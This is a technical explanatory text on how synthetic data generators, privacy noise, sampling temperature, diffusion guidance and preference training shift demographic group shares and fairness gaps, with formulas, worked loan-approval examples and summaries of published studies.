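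Separate models did not always make the data more useful. Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from the synthetic records and tested them on real people. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. With a single noise-free AIM model, AUROC was 0.7 points lower than after training on real data for white men, 1.3 lower for Black men and 1.5 lower for Black women. Separate AIM models cut the loss for Black women to 0.8 but left the losses for men almost unchanged. With MST, separate models raised the loss for Black men from 8 points to 16, even though they had more than halved the error in pairs of columns. The team hypothesizes that separate models miss some patterns useful for predicting income that a model of the whole population captures.

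### Mode collapse in GANs

A GAN can omit a group even when the training data contain plenty of examples of it. Maximum likelihood rules this out, but the GAN objective, −log 4 + 2 · JSD(P, Q), penalises it only slightly. If the generator omits a group with a small share p and keeps everything else in proportion, the objective rises by about p · log 2. For a 1% group, the objective rises from −1.386 to −1.379.

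Training makes it difficult for the generator to recover a missing group. The generator learns from the discriminator's scores for the records it has just produced. If none of those records belong to a group, the scores give no direct guidance on how to produce one that does. Mode collapse, in which the output is concentrated in a few regions of the data, can therefore persist. An ideal discriminator would push the generator out of those regions, but a real one adapts too slowly, and the generator may just move from one region to another.

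The discriminator can also have biases of its own. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a face generator, and found a systematic bias against some racialised groups, especially Black men. The discriminator also gave men with long hair lower "realness" scores than men with short hair. The scores did not simply follow the distribution of colours in the training photographs. Such scores could steer a generator away from these faces, but they do not measure the faces it produces.

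An early measurement of generated faces appeared to show amplification. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, compared the output of StyleGAN2 with its training photographs, using classifiers to label both. They scored imbalance as the KL divergence from equal shares, which is zero when half the faces have a given attribute. The score rose for all seven attributes they tested, including these four:

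| Attribute | Training photographs | StyleGAN2 output |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.059 |

If the scores use natural logarithms, the share of faces labelled Black fell from 2.5% to 1.8%, and the share with glasses fell from 20% to 16%. The scores often rose more for combinations of attributes. For age and eyeglasses together, the score rose from 0.299 to 0.408. Tan and colleagues name mode collapse as a possible cause. But they assumed that the labels were good enough, and their classifiers, which were trained on other collections of photographs, may make different errors on real and generated faces.

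In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) controlled the racial composition of several training sets and found, by contrast, that the generated faces preserved it. The imbalance grew when they used truncation, a sampling setting that raises image quality. The higher scores for StyleGAN2 are therefore weak evidence that GAN training in general amplifies imbalance.

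Changes in group size are clearer in medical tables that record each patient's group, because no classifier is needed to infer it. In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN called HealthGAN on intensive-care records. Over ten runs, the share of Black patients fell from 9.9% in the real data to 6.5% in the synthetic data, while the share of white patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%. The share of Asian patients, the smallest group, also rose, from 2.8% to 3.3%. The balance between men and women barely changed. Small groups are at greater risk of distortion, but size alone does not determine whether a group will shrink or grow.

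Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, mostly at Brunel University London, compared GANs with other generators in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (2026). They ran each generator 150 times on each of two health datasets, one with 10,000 artificial heart patients modelled on primary-care records and one with 1,879 diabetes patients. Two of the generators, CTGAN and CopulaGAN, are GANs designed for tables. Another, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses records into a few numbers and learns to turn random numbers into records. The team also ran DECAF without its fairness correction. BayesBoost, the only graphical model in the comparison, deliberately generates extra records for groups that are rare or hard to predict.

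In the plotted examples, DECAF generated no patients from two of the six ethnic categories in the heart data, and the VAE generated no Asian patients in the diabetes data. CTGAN and CopulaGAN stayed close to the real group shares. BayesBoost nearly doubled the shares of some minorities.

Preserving the group shares did not make the data useful. The next table shows how random forest classifiers trained on each version of the diabetes data performed on real patients. Precision is the fraction of positive diagnoses that are correct. The last column divides the precision for white patients by the precision for Asian patients, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

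| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision ratio, white to Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| BayesBoost | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| VAE | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| DECAF | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| CTGAN | 0.55 | 0.50 | 9.49 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 10.27 |

An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so the data from CTGAN and CopulaGAN had lost almost everything that predicts diabetes. Alattal and colleagues read the extreme ratios as severe unfairness, but the ratios may be due more to the classifiers' general failure, because the test set had only about 376 patients and Asian patients were the smallest group in it. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the VAE's data worked almost equally well for Asian patients, although the plotted example of that data contained none. This is possible if the same measurements indicate diabetes in every group.

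On the heart data, every generator's output could train a usable classifier, but errors still became less equal between groups. One score compares how often the classifier raises correct and false alarms in two groups, with 1 again meaning equality. For Black patients relative to Asian patients, the random forest's score was 1.11 after training on real data, 1.50 with BayesBoost and 1.89 with DECAF. For the "other" category, it fell from 0.98 to 0.60 with BayesBoost and to 0.37 with CTGAN. Adding minority records therefore did not keep the errors equal. Every deep model ran at its default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

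### Noise added for privacy

A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a standard way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14. The privacy guarantee requires the same noise scale whatever the size of the count, so the noise distorts small counts proportionally more. Its standard deviation is 47% of a count of 30 but only 0.5% of a count of 3,000.

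The noise averages zero, but what happens next can introduce a systematic error. A noisy count may be negative, and some generators replace negative counts with zero. If the true count is c and the noise has scale b, the average after this clipping is

c + (b/2) · e^(−c/b).

With b = 10, the noise leaves a count of 3,000 unchanged on average, but it adds an average of five nonexistent people to an empty cell. A detailed table has many empty cells, and most of a small group's cells are empty.

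For example, suppose a bank approves 90% of both a large group with 3,000 members and a small one with 30. The table divides each group into 50 combinations of income and job, and each combination into approved and refused, which makes 100 cells per group. The large group is spread evenly over the combinations, and each member of the small group has a cell to themselves. Adding noise of scale 10 to every cell and clipping the negative counts gives these expected totals:

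| | Real members | Real approval rate | Expected members after noise | Approval rate after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 3,000 | 90% | 3,138 | 86% |
| Small group | 30 | 90% | 516 | 51% |

The small group grows from 1% of the table to 14%, but most of its records now come from noise spread evenly over the cells. Half of those cells count refusals, so a parity gap of 0.35 appears where the real gap was zero.

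Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, measured how privacy noise changes group sizes in the output of three generators. PrivBayes made the groups more equal, which they call a Robin Hood effect and attribute to clipping. This effect grew as ε shrank. PATE-GAN usually made small groups even smaller, which they call a Matthew effect. DP-WGAN kept the proportions roughly right with two outcome classes and ε above 0.1, but did less well with twenty classes.

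PATE-GAN divides the real records among several "teacher" discriminators. A "student" discriminator learns from their noisy votes, and the generator trains against the student. With ten teachers, each sees only about three records from a group of 30. In a test on handwritten digits, Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights to a tenth of the largest class. PATE-GAN then produced no eights at all, even without privacy noise, so noise alone can't explain the loss. In hospital records where one sex made up less than 25% of patients, PATE-GAN barely generated that sex at almost every privacy level.

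DP-WGAN instead limits how much any single record can change its discriminator in one training step, then adds noise to the combined change. At ε of 0.1 or less, it used up its privacy budget after a few training steps, and the resulting group sizes looked random.

Classifiers trained on a generator's output usually lost more accuracy on small groups, or gave less stable results for them, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk those groups. Enlarging a group doesn't help, and the worked example suggests this is because the added records contain little information about its members. Accuracy can also fall for groups that resemble a rare one. When eights were rare, the classifiers became worse at recognising twos, fives and nines, which look similar.

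Angelozzi and Arcolezi review comparisons in which generators based on marginals, such as MST, usually preserved group fairness better than private GANs. They also tested AIM and MST on four datasets, with ε from 0.05 to 20, and found that privacy alone can still reduce both accuracy and fairness. Fairness corrections applied afterwards recovered part of the loss.

Andrey and colleagues show that privacy noise is sometimes a minor cause of error. MST's error for Black men was 16.3 points at ε = 1 and 16.0 without noise, because its tree was too simple in both cases. Noise mattered more for AIM. At ε = 1, AIM represented the more complex group in the artificial populations less accurately even when the groups were equally large, probably because noise disturbed its choice of links.

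Noise also removes much of the benefit of separate models, since each one has to estimate shared patterns again from fewer records. With AIM at ε = 10, separate models reduced the error for Black men in pairs of columns from 8.2 to 4.4 points. At ε = 1, they reduced it only from 8.6 to 8.1, and the error in combinations of three columns rose from 16.7 to 17.9.

### When the parity gap grows and when it shrinks

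Whether misfit widens or narrows a gap depends on what takes the place of the records the generator gets wrong. Suppose it reproduces the large group A correctly but gets a fraction w of group B's records wrong, and a fraction t of those wrong records are approvals. If B's real approval rate is r, its new rate is

(1 − w) · r + w · t.

If B has the lower approval rate, the gap narrows when t is above r, as long as B's new rate does not overtake A's. It widens when t is below r. In the original loan table, A's rate is 60%, B's is 30% and the gap is 0.30. With a fifth of B's records wrong, the possibilities include:

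| What the wrong records look like | Approvals among them | B's new approval rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 51% | 34.2% | 0.258 |
| Noise spread evenly over both decisions | 50% | 34.0% | 0.260 |
| B's most common decision, refusal | 0% | 24.0% | 0.360 |
| Correct mix of decisions, other columns wrong | 30% | 30.0% | 0.300 |

A model that is too simple often makes a small group look like the average, which narrows the gap. Noise moves the group's approval rate towards one half, which helps B here but would hurt a small group with a real rate of 90%. Mode collapse within a group favours its most common kind of record, so it can lower a 30% approval rate. The error in the last row affects only accuracy, because B's approval rate is correct but the synthetic records may give the wrong incomes or jobs to the people approved.

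Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey (2021), in *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data*, found that training on synthetic data can narrow or widen the gap between a model's predictions for men and women. They trained random forests to predict high income on real and synthetic versions of the Adult data, without the sex column, and compared the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. The gap between those shares was 0.18 after training on real data, 0.05 with data from CTGAN and 0.01 with data from CopulaGAN. Both GANs had weakened the correlations between columns, including those between sex and other characteristics. Data from PATE-GAN at ε = 2 had strong correlations and raised the gap to 0.45.

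In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the classifier trained on CopulaGAN's data treated men and women alike mainly because it predicted a high income for almost nobody. It identified only 426 of the 11,316 people in the test set as high earners, although 2,758 had high incomes. This result is a reason for caution about the study's recommendation to use weakly correlated synthetic data to make predictions fairer.

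PATE-GAN can also create a disparity that its training data doesn't contain. Ganev and colleagues prepared training data in which men and women had exactly the same mix of outcomes. At ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN's synthetic records showed a relationship between sex and outcome.

When a generator omits a group completely, that group has no approval rate from which to calculate a parity gap. An audit that compares only the groups present in the output would miss the omission, so auditors also have to compare each group's share of the output with its share of the training data. Even when these shares match, quality can differ between groups. In Maluleke and colleagues' experiments, the generated faces kept the racial mix of the training set, but viewers rated images of a given race best when that race was well represented in the training data.

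## How sampling settings and preference training shift the output

A generator that fits its data perfectly can still produce a different distribution, because users seldom sample from the learned distribution unchanged. They make a language model less random or an image generator follow its prompt more closely. Many developers also train the model further on people's preferences before release. Each of these steps reweights the learned probabilities by a short formula that determines the effect on each group.

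### Low temperature and the likeliest outcome

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Before the software draws a token, a setting called the temperature changes these probabilities. At temperature T, each probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the output becomes more predictable. Users often want this, because unlikely tokens are more often mistakes.

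Suppose a model has learned the loan table exactly and writes the group first, then the decision. At a temperature of 0.5, the approval rate in group A rises from 60% to

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36/0.52 ≈ 69%,

and the rate in group B falls from 30% to 0.09/0.58 ≈ 16%. The parity gap grows from 0.30 to 0.54. Group B also shrinks from 30% of the applicants to 16%, because the squaring applies to the choice of group as well.

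| Temperature | Power | Group B's share | Approved in A | Approved in B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 55% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16% | 69% | 16% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3% | 84% | 3% | 0.80 |

A temperature above 1 narrows the gap here, but in a table with many columns it also produces more nonsensical rows.

Low temperature can also narrow a gap. Suppose another bank approves 90% of one group and 70% of the other. Squaring turns these rates into 99% and 84%, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. A power k > 1 multiplies the log-odds of approval, log(r/(1 − r)), by k, which moves every rate r away from 50%. Rates on opposite sides of 50% move apart, but those on the same side eventually converge near 0% or 100% as k grows. This bank's synthetic data come closer to statistical parity than its real data, but they overstate how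 often both groups get loans.

As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token. If the user asks for rows from each group, the bank with approval rates of 60% and 30% appears to approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B, a gap of 1. The bank with rates of 90% and 70% appears to approve everyone, a gap of zero. If the software also chooses the group this way, every row for the original bank reads "group A, approved", and the data has no rows from group B.

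The order of the columns also affects the approval rates. If the model writes the decision first and the group second, squaring gives approval rates of 62% in A and 12% in B instead of 69% and 16%, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each step. At a temperature of 1, the order would make no difference.

Other settings exclude unlikely options. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. If a table has two groups and one has a 5% share, that group never appears when p = 0.9. Truncation in GANs also reduces variety to improve quality, and it increased the racial imbalance in the faces Maluleke and colleagues generated.

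### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models have a comparable setting, the guidance scale, which makes the model follow its prompt or class label more strongly. If y is the prompt and x an image, the guided model aims at the distribution

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^w.

p(x) is the probability of the image without any prompt, p(y | x) is the probability that the prompt fits the image, and w is the guidance scale. The sign ∝ means the formula omits the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At w = 1, by Bayes' rule, the right side is proportional to p(x | y), the distribution the model learned for that prompt. A larger w makes images that clearly fit the prompt more likely. Users accept less variety to get better-looking images that match their request.

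Developers implement guidance in two ways. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier estimates how well the label fits a noisy image, and the sampler moves the image in the direction that improves the fit. Classifier-free guidance uses a single network that has learned to work both with the prompt and with a blank in its place. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two results:

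guided score = blank score + w · (prompted score − blank score).

Suppose a diffusion model for the loan table receives the label "approved", and every member of a group has the same chance of approval, 60% in A and 30% in B. The ratio of B to A among the generated applicants is then

(0.30/0.70) · (0.30/0.60)^w.

Each extra unit of guidance halves B's numbers relative to A's. With the label "refused", the second factor becomes (0.70/0.40)^w, so B's numbers grow relative to A's instead.

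| Guidance scale | B's share of generated approved applicants | B's share of generated refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 10% | 57% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% |
| 7.5 | 0.2% | 97% |

Guidance therefore doesn't simply favour the majority. Group A is the majority of refused applicants at scale 1, but B has overtaken it at scale 2. The direction depends on whether the label makes a group more or less common than it is without a label. As long as each group has a single approval probability, the guided share of group a is proportional to

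P(a | y)^w · P(a)^(1−w).

Group B makes up 30% of all applicants. As the guidance scale w increases, the group's share of approved applicants starts below that, at 18%, and falls, while its share of refused applicants starts above it, at 43%, and rises. If two groups are equally common without a label, P(a)^(1−w) is the same for both, so a guidance scale of w changes their shares exactly as a temperature of 1/w would.

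### Separating guidance bias from model bias

The scale of 7.5 in the table is the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released image generator. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, point out that researchers usually measure or correct a model's bias at one such scale, although users change it freely. They split the total bias into two parts:

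total bias = (share at scale w − share at a baseline scale) + (share at the baseline scale − target share).

The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. With equal shares as the target and scale 1 as the baseline, group B's share of approved applicants at scale 3 is 45 percentage points too low. Guidance accounts for 13 of those points and the model for 32. If the target is instead the bank's own data, an ideal generator has no model bias, so guidance accounts for the whole error.

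Members of a real group differ from one another, so guidance multiplies group a's weight by the average of f(x)^w over the group, where f(x) is the probability that the label fits record x and w is the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues prove that the ratios between the groups' weights stay the same at every scale if f has the same distribution in each group, a condition called strong demographic parity.

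Two groups with the same average approval rate can still be unequally represented among the generated approved applicants. Suppose two equally large groups each have an approval rate of 50%. In the uniform group, everyone has a 50% chance of approval. In the divided group, half the members have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. The data satisfy statistical parity, but at scale 3 the average of f³ is 0.125 in the uniform group and (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365 in the divided group, so the divided group makes up 74% of the generated approved applicants.

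The theorem is about the distribution that guidance is meant to produce. The sampler applies the formula separately at each noise level, and its output doesn't follow that distribution exactly. Kim and colleagues extend the proof to the actual output only for an idealised Gaussian case.

Their remedy, StayFair, is designed to approximately meet the condition. With classifier guidance, it penalises the classifier during training when its scores are distributed differently across groups. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they varied the guidance scale from 0 to 13 and recorded how far the share of women moved. StayFair reduced the range from 20.6 percentage points to 3.5 for the label "smiling", and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair", which is much more strongly linked to gender in the data. Classifier-free guidance has no classifier to retrain, so StayFair instead shifts the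 blank prompt towards "male" or "female" until the shares at low and high scales roughly agree.

### Coloured digits and occupations

Kim and colleagues tested the mechanism on data with known shares by colouring handwritten digits red or green. The digits stood for occupations and the colours for genders. The share of red rose evenly from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without extra guidance, the shares in the generated images differed from those in the training data by 2 percentage points. The difference grew with the guidance scale, and about two thirds of the increase occurred between the two lowest scales.

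They then guided one diffusion model with two classifiers, one trained on the original digits and the other on a copy with every colour share reversed. The model amplified the colour imbalance in opposite directions, depending on the classifier. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scale and bias, because the diffusion model did not change.

The researchers asked text-to-image models for photographs of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales. They measured bias as the distance between the share of women and 50%. The table gives the distance at the worst scale, averaged over the occupations.

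| Model | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

A distance of 44.3 points means that about 94% of the people shown in a typical occupation had the same gender. On FLUX.2, StayFair roughly halved the change between guidance scales, from 15.9 points to 8.4, but most of the imbalance remained. Guidance makes these models more lopsided, but by this standard most of the bias is already present at low scales.

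Correcting a model's bias at one guidance scale doesn't ensure that it stays corrected at others. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned towards equal gender shares at scale 7.5, bias still varied by 19.3 points across scales from 2.5 to 12.5. Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales cut the variation to 12.0 points but raised the average bias from 14.1 to 16.5. Adding StayFair to the original correction cut the variation to 9.4 points and left the average bias almost unchanged, at 13.8.

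Guidance also favoured men more often than women. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations with known US workforce figures, using four wordings of the prompt. In FLUX.2, guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for occupations that are mostly male in the real world, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for those that are mostly female. They attribute this to the blank prompt, which produces mostly women. Guidance left an occupation's gender balance unchanged when it started with about 63% women in FLUX.2, or about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3. Occupations that started with a lower share of women tended to end up with even fewer.

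The formula for group shares predicts this surprising pattern. Suppose a blank prompt gives 62% women and an occupation gives 55% at scale 1. At scale 4, the odds of a woman are

(0.55/0.45)⁴ · (0.62/0.38)^(−3) ≈ 0.51,

which is a share of 34%. An occupation with a small female majority becomes one with a large male majority. When the researchers shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the balance points moved to 50% in FLUX.2 and 52% in Stable Diffusion 3, and the asymmetry shrank. They suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the training data towards women, in which case the correction backfires at the scales people use. Neither developer has published its data, so this remains a guess.

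Some occupations moved closer to equal shares as the scale rose. The pattern varied even more when faces were sorted into four racial groups. For the prompt "author", the largest group's share grew while a smaller group's shrank, and the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist". All these figures rely on an automatic classifier that assigns each face a gender or race. Its mistakes matter less when comparing two scales of one model than when comparing a model with the workforce, but they would still distort the results if a higher scale made faces easier to classify for only one group.

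### Sampling steps and added noise

A user of a diffusion model also chooses the number of denoising steps and whether to add fresh noise between them. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only such settings and kept their trained models fixed. Some of the models were trained on Biased MNIST, which gives each digit its own background colour in most images, for example 90%. Others were trained on Multi-Color MNIST, which ties two colours to each digit, one on the left and one on the right, or on BFFHQ, a set of faces that are nearly all young women or old men. They also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a prompt for a portrait of a lawyer. For each model, they measured the fraction of generated images that followed the dominant pattern, such as the usual colour for a digit.

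The same trained model could reduce or amplify the bias, depending on the sampling settings. In tests with two digits, the fraction was lower than in the training data with a low guidance scale and few steps, and higher with a high scale. In tests with faces, the fraction also rose with the guidance scale.

With all ten digits, strong guidance amplified the colours of the digits 0 to 5, as expected, but the colours of 6 to 9 appeared less often, and the grey background of the 9 disappeared. Roos and colleagues explain this by how far each colour is from grey. Guidance moves an image away from the average of all classes, and the average colour is grey. Pure red and green, which are far from grey, therefore appeared more often, while intermediate colours appeared less often. Guidance can thus remove the most common feature of a class whose typical members resemble the overall average.

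The number of sampling steps also mattered when the sampler added fresh noise. In the ten-digit model, where 90% of the training images followed the pattern, the fraction of generated images that followed it was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many. Without added noise, the number of steps made almost no difference in the digit models.

In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the share of lawyer portraits showing the stereotypical gender rose with the number of steps even without added noise, from 94.9% to 98.7%. A standard score for image quality stopped improving early, while the imbalance kept growing. Roos and colleagues don't call this amplification, because short prompts differ from the captions in the training data and they had no comparable figure for that data.

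Fresh noise had little effect on the result except in the middle of generation, between levels 40 and 5 on a noise scale that runs from 80 down to 0. In the digit model, an observer can guess the final background colour for most classes from about level 15, when the image is still very noisy. Anyone who wants to change each group's share of the output by adjusting the sampler would have to do so before the visible details form.

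Roos and colleagues offer two hypotheses for these effects. With few sampling steps, numerical errors may push an image off its usual path, and later steps correct it into a rarer kind of image. Fresh noise may make images jump between paths, more often towards the common pattern than away from it.

The second hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because adding noise and removing it exactly leaves the distribution unchanged, as Zheng and Lan showed. If 90% of images follow the pattern, for example, each image outside it may be nine times as likely to move in as each image inside is to move out, but nine times as many images are inside, so the two flows cancel. A net movement towards the common pattern therefore requires errors in the network's score or in the sampling steps.

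In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) use this amplification to reduce bias in a classifier. They train a guided diffusion model on a heavily biased image collection, typically one where 95% or more of the images follow a misleading pattern, and generate a synthetic set in which the pattern is even stronger. A classifier trained on this set learns the pattern instead of the objects. It then misclassifies the real images that break the pattern, which identifies them without anyone having to label them. A final classifier gives these images more weight. The method beat earlier ones on four benchmarks.

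### Which setting shows what the model learned

If the same model can produce a smaller or larger disparity than its training data depending on its sampling settings, a claim that it amplifies bias is incomplete unless it states those settings. For a language model, sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation draws from exactly the probabilities the model explicitly assigns to each token.

A diffusion model stores a score instead of a distribution, so the distribution of its outputs depends partly on how the sampler uses the score. Roos and colleagues propose defining the learned distribution as the one produced by following the denoising equation exactly, which in practice means using a very large number of steps. Guidance must also be off, because it changes the distribution being sampled. The coloured-digit test supports this definition, since the shares in unguided samples stayed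 close to those in the training data.

Samplers with and without added noise agree in the limit of infinitely many small steps if the score is exact. Errors in the score can give them different limits, so using many steps doesn't guarantee that they agree. The sampler without added noise is the better baseline for testing whether training introduced a disparity, because it follows a single well-defined equation and, in the digit tests, its results barely depended on the number of steps.

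Anyone who plans to release synthetic data needs to measure the output at the sampling settings they will use for the release. The loan generator learned a parity gap of 0.30, but the data it produces at a temperature of 0.5 has a gap of 0.54.

### How preference training reweights a model

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further before releasing it. They first fine-tune this base model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Further training raises the language model's expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

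Write base(y) for the starting probability of answer y, R(y) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · KL(π‖base).

Consider the distribution

G(y) = base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R(y) gives R(y) = β log(G(y)/base(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J leaves

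J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖G).

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best distribution is the one that makes the KL divergence zero. That is G, the starting distribution times exp(reward/β).

This has the same form as guidance, with exp(R(y)) in place of f and 1/β in place of w. Preference training therefore preserves the ratio between two groups, and with it the starting model's bias, if the rewards have the same distribution in both. Equal average rewards are not enough. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* for mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Training makes correct answers more common, but if one was rarer than another, it stays rarer by the same ratio, however small β is.

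A small difference in reward can change the output greatly. Suppose a model writes descriptions of borrowers, 70% from group A and 30% from group B, and descriptions of A receive a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, B's share falls to 14%. With β = 0.01, only one description in about 51,000 is of someone from B. If descriptions of B receive the higher reward instead, B's share rises to 54% at β = 0.1. Preference training can thus remove a disparity, reverse it or make it extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

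These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well before it. But they show that variety can be lost even when the algorithm works correctly, because the best solution to the objective is often to produce nearly the same output every time. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers by exactly the amount that cancels their lower starting probability. At the optimum, every answer above a chosen quality threshold is then equally likely.

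*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example closer to public opinion, in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. The standard model of such choices assigns the two answers rewards that differ by log(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. Without the penalty, training selects the first answer every time, and the view of nearly half the raters disappears. With the penalty, if the two answers start out equally likely, the share of the first answer is 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

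*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the case without a penalty "preference collapse" and notes that it most affects groups with few members among the raters. The 2024 paper's remedy is a different penalty that makes the model give answers in proportion to the raters' preferences. This would preserve a minority view at its share among the raters, who may not represent anyone else.

### A preference for typical text

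Raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model this by splitting the reward into the answer's true quality and a bonus for typical text:

R(y) = quality(y) + α · log base(y).

The term log base(y) is high for text that the base model finds likely, and α measures how much raters like such text. If training starts from this base model, the optimum becomes

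π(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to a power above 1, as with a low temperature. If α = β, the power is 2. A model that had learned the loan table would then generate records with approval rates of 69% and 16%, even if every rater considered all four kinds of record equally good. Group B's share would be 17% instead of the 16% in the temperature example, because the power applies to whole records instead of to one token at a time.

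To test whether raters have such a preference, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. In each pair, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates show the direction of the effect, but the power for any real model can't be calculated from them, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, not the log-probability of the whole answer, and because β varies between developers.

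Fine-tuning on example answers also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues asked for poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models at successive stages of training. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, a method that aims at the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. About 70% of the loss came before any preference training, so a liking for typical text can explain only part of it.

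Fine-tuning on examples does not have to narrow the output, however, because it is maximum likelihood training, whose target is the distribution of the examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question are the same. They prove that this probability differs between the model and its target by at most the square root of the KL divergence, so the difference approaches zero as the fit improves.

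They then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming tasks, some of the same models initially wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, then became less varied with fine-tuning. Too little fine-tuning data can therefore leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

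Matching the variety of the data does not guarantee matching the share in each group. For example, approval rates of 30% and 70% give the same probability that two randomly chosen decisions agree (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58), even though applicants are more than twice as likely to be approved at the higher rate.

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, which aims to recover variety without retraining by prompting the model for several answers and their probabilities instead of one answer. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out a distribution over the 50 states, the average over ten trials was close to the frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. On the poems, the preference-trained model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling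 and less than a quarter with ordinary prompts.

Verbalized sampling may not need the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. With up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.2% of the correct answers with verbalized sampling and 94.1% with the simpler prompt. Both prompts produce output closer to the text the model first learned from. For synthetic data about people, this means reproducing that text's disparities at their original size rather than achieving statistical parity.

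### Measured effects on demographic groups

Preference training moves a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, so its effect on a group depends on how reward models score that group. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in the human preference data used to train image reward models and traced how those biases carry over into the models, which developers use to tune video generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared images that differed mainly in race or gender presentation and found that every reward model tested consistently scored some groups higher. Optimising images for the scores of two popular reward models, HPS and ImageReward, turned people of various races into White people. The optimisation method, ReNO, adjusts only the starting noise of a fixed generator, so the change came from the scores rather than from new training.

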